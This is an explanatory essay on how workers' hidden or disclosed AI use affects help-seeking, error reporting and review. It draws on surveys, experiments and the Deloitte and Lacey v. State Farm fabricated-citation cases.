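A teammate who doubts Martin's figure can ask him about it. Martin can also ask a colleague before he uses it, but people may do this less often when they work with AI. Chow and colleagues collected 2,444 scenario ratings from their 248 knowledge workers. Participants imagined preparing a presentation due the same day and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. On average, these ratings were 0.24 points lower when participants had done the task with AI.

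| Task | Drop in help-seeking with AI |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 0.41 |
| Getting feedback on the work | 0.26 |
| Getting reassurance | 0.17 (not statistically reliable) |
| Searching for information | 0.12 (not statistically reliable) |

These drops are modest on a five-point scale. Whether AI assisted with the task or did it for the person made no detectable difference, perhaps because a colleague seemed unnecessary in both cases. One participant wrote, "There was no additional help needed from my colleague."

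The drop for brainstorming may do the most harm, because people who ask AI for ideas tend to get similar ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. All the ideas from people working without AI were unique, but 94 percent of those from people using ChatGPT overlapped with others. Nine participants independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

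When teammates rely on the same AI model, their agreement can make the team too confident. Suppose two analysts are each right 80 percent of the time about whether a price will rise. If they work independently and agree, they are right about 94 percent of the time. If both repeat the answer of one model that is right 80 percent of the time, they are still right only 80 percent of the time. A teammate who doesn't know that both used the same model could reasonably but mistakenly defer to them because they agree.

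*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people relied too heavily on AI advisers when several agreed, and that a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. An unassisted member who disagrees, such as Ruth, might have the same effect on a team, though the dissenters in the experiment were AI advisers.

### Why a question is also a check

Suppose Martin isn't sure whether a set of published wholesale prices includes discounts. His model can give him an answer, which may be right. If he asks Ruth instead, she finds out which source he is using and may tell him, without being asked, that it changed its definitions last year, which gives his work a review that neither of them had planned.

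If each such conversation has a 10 percent chance of revealing an error that nobody was looking for, five conversations have a 41 percent chance of revealing at least one, and ten have a 65 percent chance. Chow and colleagues did not count errors, so their study does not show how many a team misses when its members ask each other less. Some questions can go unasked without harm, since looking up a fact for someone else takes a colleague's time too.

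Other experiments partly support the idea that talking to colleagues works as a check. Natali (2026) had people solve logic puzzles with a simulated AI, and groups appeared to rely on it less than individuals did. At Procter & Gamble, each participant or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 percent of the time, compared with roughly 37 percent for individuals and pairs with AI. The researchers suggest that AI tends to affirm people's ideas, whereas human teammates challenge them. But the pairs with AI also had a human teammate, so having one was not enough to prevent the drop.

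### Shared AI workspaces

Participants in Chow and colleagues' study rated their willingness to seek help 0.31 points higher when they used AI in a workspace where colleagues could see the conversation than when they used it privately. The AI scenarios were split evenly between the two arrangements, so the average drop of 0.24 implies a drop of about 0.09 in a shared workspace and 0.39 in private. The researchers did not test these drops directly, but private use seems to account for most of the decline.

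Participants said that they would not have to explain the whole problem to a colleague who could see their conversation with the AI. The record would also prove that they had already tried to solve the problem themselves, and they would not have to admit to using AI, because the colleague would "already know". Martin's teammate could use such a workspace to see which figures came from the model before deciding whether to defer to him.

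Visibility also has drawbacks. Martin could tag Ruth into a long exchange with the model and leave her to work out what he needs, saving himself effort but making more work for her. The freelancers in Almog's experiment rejected good AI advice when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Martin might do the same if his manager used the shared workspace to judge him.

Rank may also affect who asks for help. In the AI scenarios, junior staff scored about 0.50 points lower on help-seeking than managers, and senior staff without a management role scored about 0.41 lower. Chow and colleagues conclude that the working relationships of non-managers are more vulnerable to AI. However, they compared ranks only in the AI scenarios, and the sample included only 21 managers. Junior staff may be just as reluctant to ask for help without AI, for example because they worry about looking incompetent.

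The study also provides little evidence about unassisted members, because Chow and colleagues recruited only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it. Ruth might ask Martin more questions because his model can answer them, or fewer because she doubts his answers. She may also give him less help, since Wu and Jiao found that people gave less help to colleagues they saw using more AI. If Martin wants Ruth's opinion, he would do better to send her one specific question and the figure it concerns than a link to his whole conversation with the model.

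## Are mistakes made with AI less likely to be reported?

People who hide their use of AI are probably less likely to report a mistake they made with it, because admitting the mistake can also reveal that they used it. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from older research on why people report errors and recent surveys about AI.

### Why well-led hospital units had more errors on record

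In the 1990s, the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson expected well-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors. She found they had more, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper.

Edmondson compared eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74. Drug harm that involved no human error did not follow this pattern, which makes it less likely that these units had higher error rates because their patients were sicker.

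Edmondson argued that the number of recorded errors depends on how willing people are to report them as well as on how many they make. Coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, and at 0.31 with errors that also appeared in patients' charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and this ranking closely matched the error rates.

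With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that the data could not separate errors made from errors detected, so the well-led units may have made fewer errors than the others.

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) quotes nurses from two teams in the same hospital. One said of mistakes that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while the other said, "You get put on trial!" The paper introduced the idea of team psychological safety to explain such differences. People who admit an error or ask for help risk looking incompetent. A close-knit team can still lack psychological safety, because its members may be reluctant to disagree with each other.

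Edmondson's 1999 study covered 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by seeking feedback and talking about errors, and this behavior statistically accounted for the link between psychological safety and performance. The study did not measure what share of their errors teams reported.

### Why a short error log is ambiguous

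The number of errors in a company's log depends on three things:

errors in the log = errors made × share noticed × share of noticed errors reported

Suppose a department of market analysts logs 30 errors in one quarter. Many of the analysts then start using AI, and the next quarter's log contains 18. The table gives two invented explanations for the drop.

| | Before AI | After AI: people hide its use | After AI: work improves |
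|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 150 | 60 |
| Share noticed | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of noticed errors reported | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Errors in the log | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Errors missing from the log | 70 | 132 | 42 |

In the first explanation, analysts make more errors because some of them skip their checks. Readers notice fewer because they don't know which figures came from a model, and those who notice an error are more reluctant to report it. In the second, AI makes the work more accurate. The manager sees 18 errors either way, and could praise the department for improving when errors have risen by half.

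Error logs can miss nearly all errors. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 medication errors for every one that staff reported. If staff began reporting two errors in a thousand instead of one, the number of logged errors would double even if the number of actual errors stayed the same.

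The manager could learn more by having someone check a random sample of finished reports. If a careful check of one report in ten found 15 errors, the department would be making about 150 a quarter, and its log would contain only 12 percent of them.

### How hidden AI use makes it harder to own up

Suppose Martin finds a wrong figure in his report a week after handing it over. Admitting it would cost him $200 in lost bonuses, but he would lose $1,000 if someone else found it first. If there is a 30 percent chance of that, staying silent would cost him $300 on average, so he is better off reporting the error.

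Now suppose Martin has hidden his AI use and the error would reveal it, perhaps because the figure comes from a source that does not exist. In the earlier example, disclosing it would have cost him $300 and exposure would cost him $900. A late confession might cost something in between, say $600.

| Martin's situation | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| He did not use AI | $200 | $300 |
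| He disclosed his AI use with the report | $200 | $300 |
| He hid his AI use | $800 | $570 |

In the second row, Martin has already taken the penalty for disclosing his AI use, so it no longer affects his decision. In the third row, he does better by keeping quiet. He would report the error only if the chance of someone else finding it were above about 42 percent, compared with 20 percent if he had nothing else to hide. Even if his company stopped penalizing honest mistakes, reporting the error would still cost him $600 because it would reveal his AI use. He could lose more than that, since people who use AI may get less credit for good work but no less blame for bad work.

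Many errors made with AI look like ones a person could make without it. Martin could correct a wrong total, for example, without mentioning the model. His teammate would then have the right total but might not think to check the other figures the model supplied.

### Silence about a colleague or a tool

If Martin's teammate finds the error, she has a different reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means criticizing his work. If she also mentions AI, she accuses him of something she probably can't prove, because people are bad at recognizing AI text. Correcting the figure in her own forecast and saying nothing is easier, but the client then receives a report with the wrong figure.

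Complaining to other teammates, as some recipients of workslop do, corrects the work only if someone also tells the sender or a manager.

People can also keep quiet about AI errors they catch in time. UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026), an opinion article, describes a hypothetical employee who uses a public AI tool to draft a sensitive message about someone's performance. The model invents a detail of company policy, and she corrects it and tells no one. This near miss does no harm, but a colleague who gets the same invented detail the next day has had no warning. Although the mistake was the tool's, reporting it would have revealed that she used the tool.

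HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* covers a 2026 survey of 2,400 executives and employees in the UK by Writer, which sells an AI platform to businesses. Among employees, 28 percent had seen AI tools at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behavior because they feared retaliation. Writer warns that pressure to embrace AI could keep people quiet, since a worker who complains about a tool may seem resistant to innovation. Sixteen percent were using AI systems that their employer had banned, and to report a mistake made with one, they would have to admit using it.

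These answers describe how people feel about reporting, and their behavior may differ. They may report a dangerous error despite fearing retaliation, or feel safe but not bother to report it. There may also be little overlap between the employees who had seen harmful output and those who felt unsafe reporting it. If fear was equally common among employees who had and had not seen harmful output, only about 8 percent had both seen it and felt unsafe reporting it.

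In the same survey, 90 percent of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. This figure is not directly comparable with the employees' own answers, so the gap does not necessarily show a serious misjudgment. If seven in ten employees at a company feel safe, an executive there could reasonably say that employees are comfortable, but would still be overlooking the other three in ten, who may be the ones with something to report.

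UNLEASH reports that 56 percent of employees in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey said they had made mistakes because of AI. Many people can therefore recognize such mistakes and will admit them anonymously, but the figure does not show how many told their employer.

### Psychological safety in teams that use AI

*Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm. Each additional point of psychological safety was associated with 30 percent higher odds of using AI. At a firm where about 56 percent of people use AI, that would correspond to a rise to roughly 62 percent, though a full point was a large difference among these employees. Among those who already used AI, psychological safety did not predict how often they used it or how long they had been using it.

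The study measured adoption by asking people whether they used AI tools in their workflow. Employees who felt safe may have been more likely to use AI, or just more willing to say so, in which case the study partly measured disclosure. Either way, error logs become even harder to compare across teams, because a team with more psychological safety might use more AI, make more errors with it and report a larger share of them.

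The study did not measure error reporting. *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team* (Seth and Edmondson, 2026) gives advice to leaders and does not measure it either. Seth and Edmondson argue that AI errors create "trust ambiguity", in which people lose confidence in their own judgment as well as in the AI. A team also finds it harder to work out what went wrong when nobody can see how the AI reached its answer. Seth and Edmondson advise leaders to be open about their own fallibility and to set up procedures for learning from failure.

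Public records of AI failures are unlikely to include errors that workers don't report. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) classified 286 of the 1,256 incidents in a public database as having happened at work. The database relies mostly on news reports, so it would probably never include an error that a worker quietly corrected or left in a report.

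The link between hidden AI use and unreported errors rests on Edmondson's research, surveys of people's fears, and inference. Researchers could test it by planting the same error in many AI-assisted reports. They would tell a random half of the writers that disclosing AI use could not affect their pay, then count how many in each half reported the error.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The department knew about some of Deloitte's AI use. It had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analyzing the system's code, according to a letter from Deloitte (2025) to the Department of Finance. But near the end of the project, Deloitte also used AI to shorten a court case summary and to complete and format citations. Deloitte acknowledged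 that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI, according to a letter from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025).

Both organizations missed some of the resulting errors. Deloitte told Finance that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Emails in another release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, nine of them broken links in footnotes, three days before the report was due. The official had tested the links, but the report also cited two books that did not exist, and those citations had no links to test.

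After the department published the report in July 2025, Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found errors in it and alerted the media. On August 22, a journalist told the department that Lisa Burton Crawford, the supposed author of the two books, had confirmed that neither existed. Rudge had the expertise to question the references. He also worked for neither organization, so he probably had less to lose by speaking up than a junior consultant on the project.

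Deloitte replied to the department the same day. It apologized for the inconvenience, said that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list, and did not mention AI. Five days later, the journalist pointed out that the report also contained a quotation from a judge that did not appear in the court's orders.

On September 2, Deloitte told Finance that AI tools had produced the faulty citations and that it had informed the employment department of this. The employment department objected that Deloitte had never told it. The department apparently learned about the AI from a letter Deloitte had sent to someone else.

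Deloitte may not have known the cause when it first replied, since it had only a few hours and says a further investigation identified the AI tools. But its first explanation had the same effect as Martin correcting a total without mentioning the model. The department knew some footnotes were wrong but had no reason to suspect that AI had also worked on the summary of the court case.

In its corrected report, Deloitte deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, as Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. Deloitte also disclosed the AI tool it had used to analyze code. The department had already approved that tool, and Deloitte did not blame it for the false citations. In its letter describing the changes, Deloitte did not mention adding a disclosure about the tools that did produce the false citations.

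Deloitte's statements about its internal review seem to conflict. In September, it said that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training and company policy. In an apology dated October 14, Deloitte (2025) said that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements could be true if someone read the output but did less than the firm's rules required.

An unnamed source told Tadros and Karp that an internal investigation had linked the problems to human error but had not established whether staff had used AI incorrectly. Deloitte told the department it had carried out an "independent review", although its own Chief Risk Officer directed the review. Finance later asked how independent the investigators were from the project team, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025).

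None of these accounts establishes whether anyone at Deloitte noticed a false reference before August 22 and kept quiet. The case is good evidence of poor checking and an incomplete explanation to a client, but not evidence that fear of revealing AI use stopped an employee from reporting an error.

Deloitte repaid about A$98,000 of its A$440,000 fee. The partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm by December, and the department's secretary said she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet the AI output. In October 2026, Western Australia asked for its money back after finding fake references and wrong sums in another Deloitte report (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*).

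### Blameless reporting and amnesties

*Blameless reporting* means an organization investigates what caused an error without punishing someone who reported it in good faith. UNLEASH recommends a short form where employees record what they were trying to do, which tool they used, what went wrong and what prevented harm. It also advises managers to thank people for reporting and to punish only deliberate misuse and repeated disregard of clear rules. The article does not test whether this approach uncovers more AI errors.

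If it works, the error log should get longer at first. In the example above, if people reported 60 percent of the errors they noticed instead of 30 percent, the log would grow from 18 errors to 36, even though the department still made 150. A manager who treated this as a decline in quality might punish the people who had just begun to report errors.

The company could go further by offering an *amnesty*, a promise not to punish people for AI use they had hidden. If this reduced the cost of Martin's late confession from $600 to $100, reporting his error would cost him $300 in total. Silence would still cost him $570, so he would do better to report it.

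But a company can waive only the penalties it controls. It can promise not to cut Martin's bonus, but it can't stop his teammate from thinking he is lazy or untrustworthy, or promise that a client will forgive him. If most of the $600 comes from other people's opinions, an amnesty may change very little.

Critics can reasonably object that such protections weaken accountability. Suppose checking a report takes Martin a day he values at $150 and lowers the chance of a serious error from 25 to 5 percent. If each serious error costs him $1,000, checking saves him $200 on average, more than the day is worth to him. If he can report any error without penalty, he gains nothing by checking. The client could then pay for more bad reports, even if Martin promptly admits each error.

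An employer can avoid much of this problem by penalizing skipped checks instead of missed errors. If Martin notes which figures he traced when he hands in the report, his manager can later see whether he checked a wrong figure and missed the error or never checked it. This is compatible with psychological safety, which Edmondson says does not mean "a careless sense of permissiveness". Deloitte could still discipline staff who had failed to vet AI output, while protecting a colleague who had checked the references carefully, missed an error and reported it later.

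Punishing individuals may not be enough to hold an organization accountable. Barbara Pocock, an Australian senator, argued that one partner's leaving would not change Deloitte's culture, and asked the firm to be open about what had happened. Deloitte would find it easier to be open if its staff could describe how they had used AI without risking their jobs.

Someone who skipped the checks would still have a reason to hide an error, and perhaps to claim they had done the checks. Random audits would catch some of those errors without relying on anyone to report them.

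## Do colleagues check work better when they know AI was used?

In April 2025, lawyers for Jacquelyn Lacey, who was suing the insurer State Farm, submitted a ten-page brief in which about nine of the 27 legal citations were wrong. At least two of the cited cases did not exist. One of the lawyers had used AI for part of the research, and the colleagues who used that research in the brief did not know this. The record of *Lacey v. State Farm*, C.D. Cal. (2025), includes sworn statements from three of the lawyers about what they knew and what they checked.

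Trent Copeland, a partner at the law firm Ellis George, was preparing for another trial, so he emailed his colleagues an outline with case citations. He did not mention that he had collected them partly with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tools and Google Gemini. An associate at a second firm, K&L Gates, turned the outline into a draft. He verified the cases he had found himself but not those from the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and believed its lawyers had already checked them. A K&L Gates partner commented on the draft without checking the citations either, because he had worked with Copeland for years and "did not doubt the accuracy" of his research.

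The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to manage part of the case. He could not find two of the authorities cited in the brief and asked the lawyers about them. They replaced those two and sent the brief back the same day with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. They told him they had included the two citations inadvertently but did not mention AI.

Wilner threw out the briefs and refused to order the disclosures that Lacey's lawyers had asked for. He also made the two firms pay $31,100, of which $26,100 covered his own fees. He did not punish any individual lawyer, and called the affair a "collective debacle". He wrote that the false legal authorities had at first persuaded him, and that he had almost put them in a judicial order.

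The case is good evidence that silence about AI can do harm, but weaker evidence that disclosure would have prevented the errors. Copeland, the only person who knew about the AI, did not check the citations either, although he had read the California State Bar's guidance and knew he had to verify his sources. If he had told his colleagues, they might have looked up every case, or they might have assumed, as he did, that somebody else would.

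### Why a reviewer would want to know

AI makes some mistakes that people rarely make. A tired lawyer could easily give the wrong page for a real case, as the brief did several times, but is unlikely to invent *Booth v. Allstate*, with a volume, a page number and a quotation. The lawyers later found that some of the false quotations stated the law correctly, so even an expert reading the brief for sense would have had no reason to question them, and could have caught them only by looking them up.

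*Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collects the labels that people gave to writing they suspected was AI-generated. Of 148 labels about content, 46 were about inaccuracy, including fake quotes, links to pages that don't exist, ISBNs with invalid checksums and inaccurate summaries of real sources. Some of the suspicions may have been mistaken, but the list still suggests where a reviewer could look. According to *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), AI-generated code tends to have better syntax and weaker logic than code people write. A reviewer who knows this can spend less time on form and more on whether the program does the right thing.

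Knowing about AI use can also help a reviewer decide which documents to check. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 documents and has time to check 20 of them fully, and a full check always finds any serious error. In this invented example, 30 of the documents are AI-assisted, and 30 percent of those contain a serious error, compared with 10 percent of the other 70. In total, 16 documents contain a serious error.

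| What the reviewer knows | What she checks | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI use | 20 documents at random | 3.2 |
| All 30 AI-assisted documents | 20 of those 30 | 6.0 |
| A random 15 of the 30 | Those 15 and 5 others | 5.2 |
| The 15 from the most careful AI users | Those 15 and 5 others | 2.4 |

When the reviewer knows everyone who used AI, she finds nearly twice as many errors in the same time. She still does well if a random half of the AI users don't disclose it.

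The last row assumes that people who disclose their AI use are more careful, with errors in 10 percent of their documents, compared with 50 percent for people who hide it. The reviewer does worse than if she picked documents at random, because she spends most of her time on the AI-assisted work least likely to contain errors. This pattern is plausible because people who skip their checks have the most to lose by disclosing. It would mean that Martin's honesty brought him extra scrutiny while a careless colleague escaped it.

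The reviewer also has to be right that AI-assisted documents contain more errors. If 5 percent of AI-assisted documents and 10 percent of unassisted ones contained an error, she would find about one error by checking 20 AI-assisted documents and two by checking 20 unassisted ones. She cannot tell from the labels alone which group to check, so she needs error counts from a random sample of each.

### Do reviewers find more errors?

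The example also assumes that a reviewer checks a document just as well once she knows AI helped write it. She might instead rate it lower without reading it more closely, which would hurt the author and leave the errors in place. Most experiments on the AI-use penalty measure ratings, so they cannot show whether disclosure helps a team catch mistakes.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that people often say they read AI-generated text more critically and expect to find errors in it. Knowing that a person wrote a text can make them trust it or hesitate to change it. The K&L Gates partner's respect for Copeland had much the same effect. But people's accounts of how they read don't reliably show which errors they catch.

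In a more direct test, Tang and colleagues gave 28 people, most of them students, the same three Java programs containing faulty code written by GitHub Copilot. They told a random half where the code came from. Those participants did better at validating and repairing it, while the others often didn't realize that AI had written it.

This is encouraging, but each group had only 14 people. The informed group also used Copilot more often during the task, so part of its advantage may have come from the tool rather than closer reading. Its members reported a higher mental workload, which matters to a reviewer with a long queue. All participants had instructions to look for errors, whereas the associate in the State Farm case never set out to check the outline's citations, so the study cannot show whether a label would have led him to check them.

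In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI label from the effect of the code itself. They asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations to review code while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code before ChatGPT and Copilot came out, but the researchers falsely labeled some passages as AI-generated. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without.

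Participants looked at labeled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent in more complex code. The researchers also measured thoroughness by the length of eye movements, because people who skim make longer jumps, and found no change. Twenty of the 32 participants said they had judged labeled and unlabeled code by the same criteria.

The researchers planted faults in the code but did not measure how many the participants found. Spending longer on the code may well help, since Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which time spent on faulty code was associated with finding more bugs. However, each label also showed the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. They may have needed extra time because they had more to compare. Each review also lasted no more than ten minutes, so participants may have neglected the rest of the code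 while they gave labeled passages extra attention.

Butler and colleagues found that a label made no detectable difference to the number of comments reviewers left at Microsoft, where AI use was routine. On balance, a label probably makes some reviewers look longer, and one small experiment suggests that it helps them catch errors. All of these experiments used code, which reviewers can often test by running it. A market forecast can't be tested that way, so the results may not carry over to Martin's report.

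### When there is too much to check

Reviewers need time as well as information, and AI can use up that time by increasing how much work they receive. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that it has accepted) and reached the goal in the tenth month.

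The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from roughly 11 to about 99. The number that people commented on also rose, from about 39 to 65, but mainly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

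The developers did not undo a larger share of their changes, and they were not especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though these measures could miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Like error logs, they also miss faults that nobody notices.

This company labeled pull requests that it attributed to AI. Labeled pull requests drew about 9 percent more human comments after the target was set, and took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging, than unlabeled ones of similar size by the same author in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision. These results fit the idea that people check work more closely when they know it is AI-assisted, but the company did not assign the labels at random, and AI may have written the more complicated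 changes.

By the end, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the label, so it did little to help a reviewer decide where to look. In the earlier example, if 90 of the 100 documents were AI-assisted, the reviewer would find 5.6 errors by choosing at random and 6.0 by choosing only AI-assisted ones. When only 30 documents carried the label, using it nearly doubled the number of errors she found.

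Reviewers in open-source projects seem to have cut back on reviewing all code, whether or not AI was used. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied pull requests from 224 organizations with AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 rate in pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent in those without. People were somewhat less likely to review the AI-assisted pull requests at all, but this gap vanished once the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The drop in comments per line may partly reflect longer or more repetitive code. Some pull requests counted as unassisted probably also involved AI, because the researchers could detect only AI use that left a trace.

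When time is short, a quick check of every document can help a reviewer more than labels showing which ones used AI. Suppose that six of the 16 errors in the example are invented sources, all in AI-assisted documents, and that looking up a document's sources takes a tenth as long as a full check. The reviewer could look up the sources in all 100 documents and still have time for ten full checks. She would find seven errors on average without knowing who had used AI. If she knew, she could look up sources only in the 30 AI-assisted documents and do seven more full checks, but this would raise the average only to 7.7.

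Lacey's lawyers had just 27 citations to look up. Doing so would have exposed the nonexistent cases even if Copeland had never mentioned AI.

### What recipients want to be told

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed Microsoft employees and included an open question about good and bad practice when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches them. Judging from the percentages they report, about 990 people gave usable answers.

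| What respondents wrote | Share |
|---|---|
| Read and verify the work before sending it | 63.6% |
| Understand it well enough to explain and defend it | 21.8% |
| Don't leave the recipient to do the skipped work | 18.9% |
| State that AI was involved, and how much | 11.9% |
| State what was checked and what remains unresolved | 4.8% |
| No special disclosure, or it is worse not to use AI | 5.0% |

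Respondents wrote what came to mind, and many more might have agreed with disclosure if the researchers had asked about it directly, so the low figures for disclosure do not mean that most people oppose it. But checking clearly came to mind first. One respondent wrote, "Vet what you share. If you don't understand it, don't share it."

Some respondents who saw no need for disclosure thought AI had become too ordinary to mention. Others blamed employers who demand its use. One said that they and their colleagues all ran their technical designs through AI because the company told them to. In a team like that, disclosing AI use would tell readers almost nothing they did not already assume.

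Some disclosures of AI use annoyed people more than nondisclosure did. Fourteen respondents objected to colleagues who sent AI-generated work with a request to verify it. One felt that they were "subcontracting the work to ME!" Having a second AI model check the work did not necessarily satisfy people either. One engineer complained that colleagues reviewed code by asking an AI for a generic review, which the engineer could have done alone. By that standard, much of the automated review at the company studied by He and colleagues would not count as checking.

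A more useful note would cover what the AI did, what the sender checked and what is still uncertain. Suppose Martin's report contains 40 figures. He has traced 30 of them, and his teammate has time to check ten. If he writes only that he used AI, she might pick ten at random, which would include two or three of the untraced figures on average. If he marks the ten he could not trace, she can check all of them.

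As with news readers, the extra detail may reduce trust in Martin. His teammate also has to believe him. If he claims to have traced a figure that he only glanced at, she will skip it, and his note will make any error in it harder to catch. She could use one or two of her ten checks on figures he says he traced, to get some idea of how far to rely on his notes.

### When nobody owns a judgment

Even a truthful disclosure of AI use doesn't show whether anyone understands the work and will stand behind it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* treats this as the central problem and uses scientific peer review as an example. One reviewer might work out a criticism alone and ask AI to improve the wording, while another might submit an AI-generated criticism without being able to explain it. Both would have to say they had used AI if an editor asked, but only the first could defend the criticism when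 the paper's authors challenged it.

In 2026, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, set two policies on reviewers' use of AI. One banned it, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish language but limited how much of the assessment they could delegate. The organizers used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who broke the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations. This method can show that a reviewer used a model, but not which criticisms the reviewer had thought through.

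In the State Farm case, each lawyer believed that someone else was responsible for the citations. Copeland assumed they had been checked before filing. The K&L Gates partner presumed that finalizing the brief would include a check, and the associate thought the outline had already been checked when it arrived. Rule 11 of the US federal civil rules makes the lawyer who presents a document to a court responsible for certifying, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments. Even so, none of the three looked up *Booth v. Allstate* before filing.

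*When No One Owns the Judgment* proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints". An organization names certain decisions in advance, and for each one a particular person must be able to explain the reasoning, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. For a market report, these might be the choice of competitors, the assumption about prices and the figures the forecast depends on. The manager would ask Ruth and Martin the same questions about these decisions. Martin would not have to hand over every prompt, and the checkpoints would work even if he didn't say he had used the model.

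Someone can still claim to own a judgment they do not understand. Bodkin and colleagues suggest testing this with *comprehension audits*, in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from AI. Until they can, nobody may release anything that depends on it. The proposal is for companies that develop advanced AI, and a formal version would be impractical for most teams. But a manager could pick one report a month and ask its author to explain three of its numbers. If authors expect such questions, they may also check more. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and relied less blindly on automation.

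Making people answer for AI-assisted work can be unfair if they have no real chance to check it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* refers to earlier research on "moral crumple zones", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests and no extra time could easily be in that position. The company could blame the reviewer for each faulty change without having done anything to help them find the fault.

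### What the law asks of a human overseer

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, developers must design the systems so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act does not clearly specify how much overseers must understand.

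Organizations do not have to meet these duties yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Even then, these rules will not cover most of the work that AI-assisted members hand to colleagues. Producing a market report is not a high-risk use, so nobody would have to appoint an overseer for Martin's model.

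Where the rules do apply, the overseer may still miss AI use that colleagues do not disclose. Suppose a company uses an approved system to rank job applicants and names a human resources manager to oversee it. She is trained, can see how the system ranked each person and has the authority to overrule it. A recruiter pastes interview notes into a public chatbot, asks which candidates to reject and enters the answers as his own comments. The manager compares the system's ranking with those comments, which she takes to be an independent human opinion. When the two agree, she feels reassured, although a person may not have assessed the candidate.

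The company could comply carefully with its duties for the ranking system and still have this problem, because its records would cover the system it bought but not the chatbot the recruiter opened in another window. Banning public chatbots could lead people to hide their use of them even more, and judging the manager by how often she overrules the ranking could lead her to overrule it for show.

The manager would learn more by asking the recruiter to explain some of the rejections, including ones where the ranking and the comments agree. A recruiter who had copied the chatbot's verdicts without reading the notes would struggle to answer, while one who had read both carefully might answer well and never mention the chatbot. The manager would still be wrong about where the opinion came from, but someone who understood the decision would at least have examined it.
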